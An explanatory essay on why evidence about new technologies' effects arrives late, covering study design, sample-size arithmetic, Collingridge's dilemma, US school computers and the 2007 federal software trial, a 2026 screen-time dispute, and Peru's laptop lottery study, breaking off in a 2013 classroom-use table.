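# Why the effects of new technologies on society go unmeasured for decades, and what that means for monitoring AI

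## What it takes to measure a technology's effect on society

A technology can reach most of a population long before anyone has measured what it does to the people who use it. In the autumn of 1983, for example, American public schools had about one computer for every 125 pupils, according to a survey described in *Number of Computers in Schools Doubles* (Toch, 1984). *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini et al., 2007), a large randomised study of school software, reached Congress 24 years later.

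Artificial intelligence has revived debate about this gap. Amy Orben of Cambridge and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell, who study the effects of digital technology, argued in *Science* in 2025 that evidence on digital products now arrives too late for governments to use. In the University of Cambridge's account of the paper, Matias says that products change daily or weekly, and a study can be out of date before researchers finish it. The two attribute some of the delay to a lack of money and of access to company data. But measuring an effect on people is hard even with willing schools and a good budget, whether the technology helps, harms or has no effect.

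### Use, correlation and cause

Suppose a secondary school buys a laptop for each of its thirteen-year-olds. Within a week the school has usage data, which are records of what people do with a product, such as who logged in, for how long, and on which program. The software creates these records automatically, so they cost almost nothing. They measure exposure, meaning how much of a technology a person used and which parts of it, but not whether any student's mathematics improved.

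The school can combine test scores with the laptop logs to see whether pupils who spend more time on the laptops score higher. If they do, practice may have helped them, or conscientious pupils may do more homework on the laptops and would have done just as well on paper. The bias can also run the opposite way. If teachers send struggling pupils to the practice software, heavy use will go with low marks even when the software helps everyone who uses it.

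The effect of laptops on these pupils' scores is the difference between the scores they got and the scores they would have got without laptops. Nobody can observe the second set of scores, so every research design is a way to find a substitute for them.

In the 2007 study by Dynarski and colleagues, software logs showed that fourth-grade pupils (nine- and ten-year-olds) used one reading product for about 7 hours a year and another for about 20. The products also appeared to help more in classes whose teachers reported more use. Yet when the researchers compared teachers randomly assigned to use the software with teachers who were not, the difference in their pupils' reading scores was not statistically significant. They warn against interpreting the link with hours of use as causal, because the schools had volunteered and differed in ways that nobody had recorded. A software company could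 therefore report that link accurately and still mislead a school board.

### Finding a stand-in

A baseline is a measurement of the outcome taken before the technology arrives. Say a school's pupils average 60 out of 100 on a maths test in September, get laptops in October, and average 63 on an equally difficult test in June. Pupils learn over a year even without laptops, so the three-point gain alone doesn't show the laptops' effect. The school also needs a comparison group of similar pupils without laptops, whose scores show what would have happened anyway. If pupils at another school without laptops went from 60 to 62 over the same period, the laptops account for one point, provided both schools would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

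Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, so researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the outcome among people. If the SD of the maths scores is 15, the laptops' one-point effect is 1/15, or about 0.07 SD. An effect of 0.2 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.05 SD to about the 52nd.

The main difficulty with comparing a school that buys laptops with one that doesn't is the assumption that the two would otherwise have changed in the same way. A head teacher who buys laptops may also be an energetic one who hired two good maths teachers that summer. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the technology by chance. For example, researchers could take forty schools that all want laptops, draw twenty at random to receive them, and make the others wait. Energetic heads would then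 be split roughly evenly between the two groups, as would factors nobody thought to measure, such as a teacher's gift for motivating a class. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what luck in the draw would produce, comes from the laptops.

Often nobody will agree to a lottery, or the laptops have already gone out. Researchers can then look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of timing or rules decides who gets the technology, as a lottery would. For example, the supplier might have run out of stock halfway through an alphabetical delivery list, so schools further down waited a year. Comparing early and late schools is persuasive as long as the accident had nothing to do with maths scores. If the supplier had quietly served the keenest schools first, the comparison would have the same flaw as one with the school across town, and the flaw would be harder to spot.

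All of these designs assume that the technology does not reach the comparison group. If a study randomly gives laptops to half of a class, the other pupils will look over their classmates' shoulders and borrow the machines at lunch, and the teacher will rewrite lessons for everybody. This is spillover, an effect on people who do not have the technology through those who do. Spillover that helps the pupils without laptops shrinks the measured difference between the groups, so the study underestimates the laptops' benefit. If it hurts them, for example because the teacher spends lesson time fixing machines, the laptops look better than they are.

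Spillover also makes research on social media harder to interpret. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, note that observational studies, which record what people do without intervening, often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or null results. Reviewers usually give more weight to the trials. That is reasonable for the effect of a teenager's own use on that teenager, but much less clearly so for an effect that works through a whole friendship group, because taking one member off a platform doesn't change the group's habits.

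The standard remedy is to randomise whole groups. The textbook chapter *Cluster Randomized Controlled Trials* cites avoiding such "contamination" as a reason to do so, along with the practical difficulty of treating children in one classroom differently. Randomising groups requires a much larger sample.

### How many people a study needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. By convention researchers aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a trial with two equal groups, those conventions lead to a short rule:

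n per group = 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in SD. The derivation is brief. With n people in each group, luck alone makes the difference between the two averages vary by about √(2/n) SD, a quantity known as the standard error. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a true effect to clear that bar four times out of five, it has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, so d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the rule. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs randomised trials of social programmes, has the general formula, which reduces to this one for an even split. Lehr (1992) rounded the constant up to 16 in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, so that pharmaceutical statisticians could do the sum in meetings.

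A study needs about 390 people per group to have the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 6,300, sixteen times as many, to detect an effect of 0.05. Researchers have to choose the sample size before they know how large the effect is. *Sample size calculations*, an article on medical trials, works through a case where plausible assumptions from earlier studies lead to anything from 75 to 4,624 patients per group. It also calls the 80% convention "logically unsupportable".

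A trial that randomises whole classes needs more pupils than one that randomises individuals. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a neighbourhood, so their scores resemble one another and the twenty-fifth pupil adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in scores that lies between classes. J-PAL's correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the class size. For classes of 25 and an ICC of 0.15, the multiplier is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6.

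| True effect (SD) | Per group, pupils randomised singly | Per group, classes of 25 randomised | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 290 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 1,800 | 72 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 7,200 | 290 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 29,000 | 1,160 |

The correlation of 0.15 is ordinary. In *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education*, Hedges and Hedberg used national surveys to estimate the correlation between pupils in the same American school. Their estimates were roughly 0.05 to 0.14 for low-achieving schools, depending on grade and subject, and higher for schools in general.

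An effect of 0.05 SD is too small to matter for one pupil, but it can matter across a population. Suppose 10% of teenagers score above the line for depression on a questionnaire, and a technology worsens everyone's score by 0.05 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the line rises to about 10.9%, which is some 180,000 more teenagers in a country with 20 million of them. J-PAL cautions that the old rule of thumb, by which 0.2 SD counts as "small", comes from laboratory experiments on undergraduates, and that education researchers have argued for planning studies around smaller effects.

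Most studies of school software before 2007 were far below this scale. Dynarski and colleagues cite a 2003 review in which half the studies had fewer than 50 pupils. A study with two groups of 25 has 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 SD or more. A positive estimate from such a study is significant only if it exceeds about 0.55 SD, so if the true effect is 0.1 SD, every significant positive result is at least five times too large. The 2007 study could detect effects as small as 0.09 to 0.13 SD, depending on the grade, so even it would probably have missed an effect of 0.05 SD.

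Measuring outcomes before a technology arrives reduces the sample a study needs. Hedges and Hedberg calculated what a trial with thirty schools in each group and sixty pupils per school could detect. Without an earlier test score for each pupil, the smallest detectable effect was typically above 0.35 SD, and with one it was 0.20 or less. Getting the same improvement by enlarging the trial would take many more schools, since halving the detectable effect normally requires four times the sample. In a study of school laptops, the earlier test has to be given before the laptops arrive.

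Waiting also makes effects harder to measure because people in the comparison group start using the technology. The rule above assumes that everyone in one group uses it and nobody in the other does. When the gap in use between the groups is smaller, the required sample is multiplied by one over the square of that gap. J-PAL gives the example of a programme that only half of the intended people take up, which requires four times the sample. Similarly, once 60% of the comparison pupils have a laptop at home, the gap is at most 0.4 and the study needs at least about six times the sample. At 90% it needs at least 100 times the sample, and at full coverage no sample is large enough.

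Dynarski and colleagues considered testing the effect of putting computers into classrooms, but they would have had to work with the few schools that still had none, so they tested particular software products instead. Some study designs still work after deployment (putting a technology into the hands of real users outside a test). In what J-PAL calls an encouragement design, everybody has access to the technology, and a randomly chosen group is encouraged to use it. But if the encouragement raises use by ten percentage points, the study again needs about a hundred times as many participants as one in which everyone in one group uses the technology and no one in the other does.

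### Evidence lag

Comparing delays across technologies requires measuring each one between the same two points. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on how long medical research takes to reach patients and found that few were comparable, because each timed a different part of the process. Three estimates agreed on 17 years although they measured different, partly overlapping parts, as *How long does biomedical research take?* points out.

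Evidence lag is the number of years from wide use of a technology to the first published causal estimate from a large study. Wide use starts in the first year when at least half of the group concerned (schools, homes, teenagers) has the technology. For computers in American public schools, that was 1983, when the share of schools with at least one rose from 30% to 68%; Education Week (1985) reported a share of 85% a year later. Few people need any given medicine, so for medicines the lag is counted instead from the year the medicine goes on sale.

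The lag ends in the year of publication of the first study that used random assignment or a natural experiment and was large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD with 80% power, after allowing for whole-group randomisation. The year of publication is used instead of the year of data collection because outsiders can act on a result only once they can read it. The study has to estimate the effect on the outcome that people hoped for or feared, so a study of test scores does not end the lag for mental health. A null result also ends the lag. If a trial comes before wide use, the lag is zero or negative.

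The threshold of half is arbitrary. In 1983, schools that had computers had one for every 92 pupils, or about twenty minutes per pupil in a thirty-hour week. Someone who considers that too little to count as wide use could reasonably start counting the lag some years later. Under the rule as it stands, the lag for American school computers is at most 24 years, and shorter if an earlier study qualifies.

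### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem that such delays create in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, people can easily change a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the dependence on oil. By the time the effects were clear, decades later, roads, suburbs and jobs had grown up around the car. Technologies become entrenched this way because changing one means changing the others that depend on it and, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival form around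 it.

The sample sizes needed to detect small effects make the dilemma somewhat worse than Collingridge described. He wrote as though consequences eventually become apparent, which is true of smog, but a shift of 0.05 SD in reading scores or mood may never become apparent to anyone without a baseline and a comparison group. The chance to get either disappears as the technology spreads, so some of the information that people lack early on can only be collected then.

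Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects, but he did not conclude that society should hold new technologies back until somebody has proved them safe. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it with little loss. He also recommended keeping several technical options open so that nobody depends on one. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it.

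Croy (1996) applies the argument to teaching software in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* and raises an awkward objection to the remedy. Finding mistakes quickly costs money, and early on nobody knows which mistakes to look for or how much to spend looking. In 1908, for example, nobody had the foresight or the instruments to monitor exhaust fumes. But Croy thinks ignorance comes in degrees. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990 was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908, because so much was already known about cars. That seems right, and it suggests a modest first step. A school buying laptops cannot foresee all their effects, but it knows they might change test scores, so it can give the test before the laptops arrive.

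## Computers in American schools, 1983 to today

In 1983 a federal commission's report, *A Nation at Risk*, recommended that every high school student study computer science. Schools were already buying computers. The share of schools with at least one rose from about 18% in 1981 to about 95% in 1987, according to *Power On! New Tools for Teaching and Learning* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

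Pupils got little time on computers in the 1980s. By 1988 public schools had roughly one computer for every 30 pupils, up from one for every 125 in 1983. Pupils who used computers averaged little more than an hour a week, about 4% of their lesson time. A national survey in 1985–86 found that teachers mostly used the machines to teach pupils about computers and seldom used them for other subjects.

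The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the research so far gave an "incomplete and somewhat impressionistic" picture of whether the technology worked, but it was still optimistic. It cited one recent study in which elementary pupils who practised maths on a computer gained one to eight months of schooling over classmates who did not, and it concluded that the right software under a competent teacher could meet specific teaching goals. It recommended more computers in schools. It also recommended federal research on whether the products already on sale were effective, because it thought nobody else would fund that research adequately.

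Computers arrived in schools much faster than the research did. *Fostering the Use of Educational Technology* (Glennan and Melmed, 1996) reports that schools had one computer for every nine pupils by 1995 and spent about $3 billion on computers and networks in 1994. *A Retrospective on Twenty Years of Education Technology Policy* (Culp, Honey and Mandinach, 2003) puts public and private investment over the previous ten years at more than $40 billion, including training and technical support.

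Culp and her colleagues also read 28 influential policy reports from those two decades to see what reasons they gave for investing in school computers. Some argued that computers could solve particular teaching problems, such as reaching pupils in remote places. Others said computers would move teachers away from lecturing, or that the country's economy needed workers with computer skills. Test scores are direct evidence about only the first of these arguments. A school board that buys computers to prepare pupils for office jobs can reasonably ignore a trial of reading software, which may partly explain why weak evidence on learning did so little to slow the buying.

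By 2006 there were about four pupils per computer. The next stage was one-to-one computing, meaning a device for every pupil. *What the Massive Shift to 1-to-1 Computing Means for Schools, in Charts* (Bushweller, 2022) reports a survey in which about two-thirds of district leaders recalled having a device for every middle and high school pupil before the pandemic, and about 40% recalled the same for elementary schools. When the pandemic closed schools, lessons went online. In December 2024 the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the Education Department's statistical agency, surveyed 1,490 public schools. According to its report, *More than Half of Public School Leaders Say Cell Phones Hurt Academic Performance* (2025), 88% had a device for every pupil that school year.

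### Thousands of studies

Larry Cuban, a historian of schooling at Stanford who sat on the advisory panel for the 1988 report, wrote a blog post in 2010 on why so much research on classroom computers had settled so little. In the post, *Does Classroom Use of Computers Cause Gains in Students' Academic Achievement?*, which he updated during the pandemic, Cuban writes that researchers have done thousands of studies since the early 1980s, and that many found tiny gains or no significant difference.

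Cuban's main explanation is cost. The cheapest studies ask teachers and pupils what they think of classroom computers. The next cheapest test two classes before and after a topic that only one of them studies with computers. Neither kind shows that the computers caused a difference, since keener teachers may have volunteered for the computer lessons. Randomised designs deal with this, but he calls them uncommon and usually too expensive. So decades of new studies added very few that could show whether computers made a difference.

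He also thinks many researchers measured the wrong thing. Districts counted machines, which doesn't show whether anyone taught with them. After nearly thirty years of access, he writes, a little over 60% of teachers used computers for instruction at least once a week. He also says that most teachers are occasional users or non-users, which seems to conflict with that figure unless he means daily lessons. If half the teachers in well-equipped schools don't use the equipment, a study comparing those schools with poorly equipped ones will underestimate its effect on the pupils who do use it.

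Cuban added in the update that districts had once justified the purchases by promising better results, but later needed the devices because states were moving standardised tests online and, in 2020, because there was no other way to hold lessons. By then, evidence about learning had little influence on whether a district bought them.

### What the President's advisers asked for

In April 1995 the President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) set up a panel on educational technology under David Shaw, a computer scientist who had founded an investment firm. The panel published its report in March 1997. *Using Technology for Education* (1997), a summary by the American Institute of Physics, lists six recommendations, most of which would have pleased companies that sold to schools. The panel wanted technology's share of school spending to rise from about 1.3% to at least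 5%, or about $13 billion a year, with at least 30% of technology budgets going to teacher training.

The sixth was a large programme of experimental research. At the time, less than 0.1% of spending on schools went to finding out which teaching methods worked. The panel wanted at least 0.5%, or about $1.5 billion a year. It argued that the federal government should pay because no state, town or company could capture more than a small part of the benefit from such research, so each would spend too little on it. A Clinton White House summary contrasted school spending with that of drug companies, which put nearly a quarter of their expenditure into developing and testing new drugs. Drug companies have more reason to pay for research because they own the drugs they test, whereas nobody owns a better way of teaching fractions.

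In June 1998 the committee wrote to President Clinton about progress. It called the research programme the report's highest-priority recommendation and welcomed the $75 million that Clinton had requested for the 1999 budget as "a first step" (PCAST, 1998). The request was 5% of the annual target, with $50 million for the Education Department and $25 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research.

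The programme that opened in February 1999, the Interagency Education Research Initiative, had $30 million. The NSF contributed $22 million, close to its share of the request, and the Education Department contributed $8 million, less than a sixth of its share (Viadero 1999, *$30 Million in Grants Will Support Research Across Diverse Fields*). The subject had also changed. The grants were for early reading, maths and science and for teacher preparation, and James Griffin, who led the initiative for the department, told Viadero that "we're not funding research on technology per se", only on technology as a tool in those areas.

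The agencies had hoped to support 50 studies but paid for 14 in the first year, according to Viadero (2000), in *Interdisciplinary Studies*. One involved a computer tutor that listened to children reading aloud. The largest grant, $4.1 million, went to a study of four school-reform programmes in 125 schools, and nearly $4 million went to an early-reading project that included brain scans. These may well have been good studies, but few could have shown a school district whether its computers were worth buying.

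Funding rose to $38 million in the second year, and Clinton asked for $50 million for the third, 2001. According to the National Science Foundation's 2004 call for proposals, *Interagency Education Research Initiative (IERI)*, the agencies ended their joint competition after five years and continued separately, and the NSF planned to spend about $22 million that year. If funding reached $50 million in each of the last three joint years, the five years cost $218 million in total, which would have lasted less than two months at the panel's target rate.

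Congress created a stronger research body in 2002, the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), inside the Education Department. According to an appendix to the National Academies' *The Future of Education Research at IES* (2022), the institute made 1,103 awards under its main research grant programme, worth $1.95 billion. That is about sixteen months of spending at the $1.5 billion a year PCAST proposed, and less after adjusting for inflation. The institute also ran evaluations and collected statistics, so the figure understates what the government spent on education research, though not by enough to suggest that spending ever approached PCAST's target.

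### The trial that Congress ordered

In the No Child Left Behind Act, the federal school law of 2001, Congress also required a national study, with control groups, of whether educational technology raises achievement. The result was the 2007 study by Dynarski and colleagues.

The Education Department invited companies to submit their software, received 160 submissions, and finished choosing in January 2004, with 16 products for reading in first and fourth grade, maths in sixth grade, and algebra. Expert panels favoured products with some earlier evidence of effectiveness, and twelve of the sixteen had won awards or been nominated for them. The department knew that this could bias the study towards good results, but accepted it because it did not want to spend money testing products with no such evidence.

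The researchers then recruited 33 districts and 132 schools, concentrating on poor areas with low test scores and on schools that did not already use similar software. Within each school they randomly assigned volunteer teachers, 439 in all, to use a product or to teach as they normally would. Randomising within schools meant both groups of teachers had the same head and drew pupils from the same neighbourhood. The companies trained the teachers, who could stop using a product they disliked, so the conditions were close to those a district would face if it bought the software itself. Pupils took tests in autumn 2004 and again in spring 2005.

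| | Teachers | Pupils | Logged use per pupil, hours a year | Spring score, software classes | Spring score, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 1 | 169 | 2,619 | almost 30 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Reading, grade 4 | 118 | 2,265 | 7 and 20 (two products) | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Maths, grade 6 | 81 | 3,136 | 17 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra | 71 | 1,404 | 15 | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 99 on which the national average is 50 and the SD is about 21. The algebra row gives the percentage of correct answers. The largest gap on the national scale, in sixth-grade maths, is about 0.07 SD. In algebra, the classes without software did slightly better. None of the differences was statistically significant, and results on the districts' own tests followed a similar pattern.

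The software had been chosen partly because of earlier studies, at least some of which had reported benefits. If those studies had been a good guide, the software should have done better than it did. The result is what one would expect if many of the earlier positive findings came from small samples and self-selected classes.

Observers visited each class three times. In the software classes, they saw pupils working on their own more often and teachers lecturing less and helping individuals more. Nearly all the teachers said they would use the products again. Advocates who wanted computers to change how teachers teach got some of what they hoped for, but there was no measurable change in what pupils learned. A survey of teachers' satisfaction, the cheapest design on Cuban's list, would therefore have given a misleading answer about test scores.

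Exposure was hard to measure. Sixth-grade teachers reported 51 hours of use of the study products over the year, but the software's records, which covered two of the three products, showed about 17 hours per pupil. The figures aren't directly comparable, because teachers counted class sessions and the software counted only the time each pupil was logged on. Still, a researcher with only the teachers' reports would have estimated about three times the exposure that the software recorded.

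### The second year

The teachers in the first year were new to the products and might have got better results with practice. To find out, the researchers followed a second cohort of pupils in 2005–06, before the first report came out. The second year covered 10 products, 23 districts, 77 schools, 176 teachers and 3,280 pupils. Only 115 of the first-year teachers (27%) carried on, because others had moved school or grade or had left teaching. Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) published the results in the study's second report.

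For those 115 teachers, a year's experience made no significant difference to the software's effect on reading in either grade. In sixth-grade maths the effect was negative in the first year and significantly more negative in the second. In algebra the effect improved significantly. Time on the software also changed, falling in first grade from about 43 hours per pupil to about 20, but changes in use did not explain changes in effect. The researchers had no money to observe classrooms in the second year, so they could not tell what the teachers were doing differently.

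The 2009 report was also the first to give results for individual products. The companies had volunteered on the understanding that the researchers would publish only averages for groups of products, so the study team had to ask for their consent to publish individual results. The averages cost less to estimate, and they answered Congress's question about technology in general. But school districts choose among particular products, and for two years the study could not help them choose.

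Campuzano and colleagues reported that only one of the ten products, a fourth-grade reading programme called LeapTrack, had a significant positive effect. This is weak evidence that it worked. Even if none of the products had any effect, each would have a 2.5% chance of showing a significant positive one, so the chance of at least one such result would be about 22%. LeapTrack may have worked, but a district would have wanted to see the result again before buying it.

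### What the trial left open

Dynarski and colleagues tested whether access to certain software, used for roughly a tenth of lesson time, improved reading or maths scores over a year. They cautioned that their findings did not extend to other subjects or to other uses of computers, such as word processing and internet searches. The schools were poorer than average, and the teachers were volunteers. Control teachers could use whatever software their classrooms already had, and some did, so the study measured the gain from adding a product to a classroom with some technology, not the gain from having any technology at all.

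Most important for what happened later, the trial didn't test giving every child a computer. All the classes were in schools that owned machines, and pupils in most grades used the software being tested for 15 to 30 hours a year, whereas a pupil with her own laptop may use it for several hours a day in every subject. Researchers tested that elsewhere, including in rural Peru. The trial also couldn't show the effect of using software year after year, because the second cohort consisted of new pupils. A child who practised reading on a computer from first grade to sixth might gain or lose a little each year, and a one-year trial that couldn't detect effects much smaller than 0.1 SD would miss the change.

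Evidence on the effects of computers in American schools took 24 years to arrive. For the first 18 or so, nobody had ordered a trial. The trial took a little over five years, from the law that ordered it to the report.

### The dispute of 2026

On 15 January 2026, Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who runs an education consulting company, told the Senate Commerce Committee that school technology makes children learn less. More than two million people have watched the testimony on C-SPAN's YouTube channel, and some states are considering restrictions on school devices. Horvath's *Written Testimony* presents three main lines of evidence.

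The first is a correlation in international tests. In PISA, which tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries, pupils who report more computer time at school have lower scores in reading, maths and science. Horvath finds a similar pattern in TIMSS, a test of younger pupils in maths and science, and in PIRLS, a reading test. He also says that scores in many countries stalled or fell after schools adopted digital technology.

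His second line of evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Horvath gathers 398 of them, covering more than 21,000 studies of educational technology. Their average effect is positive. He subtracts 0.42 standard deviations from each average because he takes 0.42 to be the typical effect of ordinary classroom teaching and considers a tool that falls short of it worse than no tool. His testimony includes only the adjusted figures, but adding back 0.42 recovers the originals.

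| Type of technology | Effect before the subtraction (SD) | Horvath's adjusted effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| All educational technology | +0.29 | −0.13 |
| Intelligent tutoring systems | +0.52 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics software and tools | +0.33 | −0.09 |
| Online and distance learning | +0.20 | −0.22 |
| A laptop for every pupil | +0.12 | −0.30 |

Horvath's third argument is about attention. People lose time, make more errors and remember less when they switch between tasks, and he argues that screens train children to switch constantly. He cites research in which readers understood texts 0.16 SD better on paper than on a screen, and in which students learned 0.21 SD more from handwritten notes than from typed ones.

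Matt Barnum, the ideas editor of the education news site Chalkbeat, found significant weaknesses in this evidence. In *A viral case against screens in schools is winning converts*, he points out that the first line of evidence is only a correlation, and that scores fell over a period that also included the pandemic and a large increase in screen use outside school. Low scores may also lead to heavy computer use in class, rather than result from it. Horvath readily accepts that his data do not prove causation.

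The second line has a more basic problem. Elizabeth Tipton, a statistician at Northwestern University who describes herself as an ed-tech sceptic, told Barnum that the 0.42 benchmark is wildly unrealistic. In a well-designed study both groups of pupils receive some kind of teaching, so the difference between them is what the technology adds to ordinary teaching, and any effect above zero is encouraging. Horvath's method subtracts the value of ordinary teaching a second time, which makes the technology look worse than it is. If a software class and a comparison class learn the same amount, the study's effect is zero, but his method turns it into −0.42, which looks like serious harm.

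A better argument concerns value for money. If other things a school could buy usually show effects of about 0.42 in studies of similar quality, and a laptop for every pupil shows 0.12, a school might do better to spend its money elsewhere. But that doesn't support Horvath's claim to the senators that "when tech enters education, learning goes down".

Tipton also objects that education research contains many poor studies, which a good summary has to weed out. Horvath summarised other summaries, so the weaknesses of the original studies are hard to see, and she worries about "garbage in, garbage out". The technology also changes so fast that old results soon stop describing current products. Pooling doesn't solve either problem. Averaging a thousand studies removes most of the random error, but if keen teachers volunteered for the computer classes in all thousand, the average will still contain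 that bias. Her objection applies equally to anyone who quotes the +0.29 as proof that school technology works. Horvath himself says that education research inflates positive effects, and the 2007 trial gives some reason to agree with him, but nobody knows whether 0.42 is the right correction.

Barnum thinks Horvath's third line of evidence, the comparisons of paper and screen, is his strongest, although researchers still debate it. These comparisons do not depend on the 0.42 benchmark, because the comparison group read on paper or wrote by hand. Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Virginia, told Barnum that he worries especially about distraction, since children with a laptop will find something more fun to do on it. Horvath overstates the evidence here too. He tells the senators that students are off-task for up to 38 minutes of every hour on classroom devices,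 but he cites a 2014 study of unregulated laptop use in large lecture classes, which is weak evidence about a fourth-grade classroom with a teacher walking around it.

Horvath replies to critics of his evidence that studies in social science always have limits and that people should judge the weight and coherence of the whole. He also told Chalkbeat that the burden of proof belongs to the companies selling the technology, and that researchers have come much nearer to proving harm than to proving benefit. Placing the burden of proof on companies is persuasive as a rule for spending public money. Horvath has recommended to Congress that federally funded school technology should show benefits in independent, replicated trials before large-scale use, and Tipton's complaint about poor studies supports the same approach. But his claim that researchers are nearer to proving harm needs its own evidence.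 The largest federal trial found no significant harm or benefit on average, and it tested products that few schools would recognise now.

So the two sides are relying on correlations and old studies to argue about one-to-one computing, which 88% of schools already have. Researchers planning a new American trial would now struggle to find schools without devices to use as a comparison. With funding, they could still randomise schools to different ways of using the devices, such as paper or digital textbooks, or limits on daily screen time.

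### The institute that ran the trial

The Institute of Education Sciences, which would normally commission such a trial, has lost most of its staff. According to *Institute of Education Sciences*, a December 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, 170 of the institute's 192 staff left in the year to January 2026, most of them through layoffs that the Education Department announced in March 2025. The statistics centre, which produced the 88% figure, went from 104 people to 12. The post of commissioner at the evaluation centre, which published the 2007 trial, has been vacant since July 2025.

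The department also terminated 108 of the institute's contracts from February 2025, including some for studies that the law requires, without consulting the institute's acting director. At the time of the layoffs, the department said the institute needed 20 people to meet its legal duties, but GAO found no analysis behind that number. By September 2025 the institute had begun to rebuild. It hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off, advertised at least twelve more posts, and reinstated some of the contracts, but it still has no strategic plan.

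The department says the cuts are part of a wider effort to make the institute more efficient and rethink its work, and a spokesperson said the auditors' report ignores "the bigger picture" (Blake, 2026, *Layoffs Put Education Department's Research Arm 'At Risk'*). A smaller institute could in principle run one good trial of classroom devices, since outside contractors did most of the work on the last one. But it would need staff who know how to design and supervise such a contract, and 64 education research analysts and 50 statisticians received layoff notices in March 2025.

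## Laptop programmes that were measured: Peru, France and one American district

Researchers in rural Peru did run a trial of giving every child a laptop, and they started while the machines were still arriving.

In 2005, a team at the MIT Media Lab announced One Laptop per Child, a project to get cheap laptops to children in poor countries. Forty countries took part, and Peru deployed the most laptops, 902,000. The laptop, called the XO, cost governments about $200. It came with 39 programs and about 200 e-books but had no internet access in Peru's rural schools.

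### The lottery

Peru's government launched its laptop programme in 2008, beginning in the poorest regions. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a lottery there that chose 567 of 956 rural primary schools to get a laptop for every pupil. The lottery was held separately within groups of schools that were similar in region, size and share of pupils too old for their grade.

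The first results came out in February 2012, about three years after the laptops arrived. *Technology and Child Development* (2012) compared 319 of the schools after 15 months and reported some gains in general cognitive skills but no effect on enrolment or on maths and language scores. In the journal version, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) again found no effect on test scores, although laptop schools had 1.18 computers per pupil against 0.12 in the others, and their pupils used computers much more.

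The government had decided to give laptops to the schools without them in this evaluation once it ended in 2011, so researchers could not use those schools to measure the effects of five or ten years with laptops. A longer study was possible only because the lottery had covered more schools than the evaluation used. Cueto and colleagues excluded the 320 schools selected for the evaluation, and 105 one-teacher schools because the government had equipped every school of that type. That left 531 schools, of which the lottery had assigned 296 to get laptops and 235 to go without. The evaluation had taken whole groups from the draw, so the assignment of laptops among the remaining schools was still random.

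### Ten years of records

The follow-up relied mostly on records that Peru's education ministry kept anyway. Second graders sat national exams in maths and reading every year from 2007 to 2016, which gave the researchers two years of baseline scores at no extra cost. A school census counted how many pupils moved up a grade each year. From 2012 a national register recorded every pupil's school and grade, and later any university application. The researchers used the register's data up to 2019.

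Over the eight years of exams after the laptops arrived, pupils in laptop schools scored 0.04 SD lower in maths and 0.06 SD lower in reading, but neither difference is statistically significant. The margins of error rule out gains of more than about 0.05 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in reading, but they extend down to about −0.14 SD, so the exams alone can't exclude a moderate loss. There is good reason to doubt a loss, though, because the schools due to get laptops already scored about 0.06 SD lower in maths in the two years before, a gap that chance in the random draw could easily produce.

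The clearest sign of harm is that pupils in laptop schools were slightly less likely to move up a grade. Each year 86.9% of pupils in the comparison schools moved up, and the figure was 1.0 percentage point lower in laptop schools. VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025), the researchers' own summary, notes that this result is significant at the 5% level on its own, but only just at the 10% level after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Pupils in laptop schools were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but just as likely to finish it eventually. That would fit a small rise in grade repetition, but the estimate for finishing on time is not significant after correction.

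Each cohort had had laptops for only two years when it sat the second-grade exams, so those results can't show the effect of a whole childhood with laptops. The researchers also matched pupils to their eighth-grade exams, which they sat in secondary school. The differences were 0.03 SD in maths and −0.01 SD in reading, both well within the margin of error.

### What happened in the classroom

In November 2013 the researchers surveyed teachers and older pupils in 140 of the schools. The table shows their answers and the number of laptops per pupil in the full sample that year. The right-hand column is the comparison figure plus the estimated effect of the programme.

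| 2013 | Comparison schools | Laptop schools |
|---|---|---|
| XO laptops per pupil | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Teachers trained to use the XO | 28% | 63% |
| Hours a week teachers used computers in class | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Of those, hours in maths | 0.7 | 1.0 |
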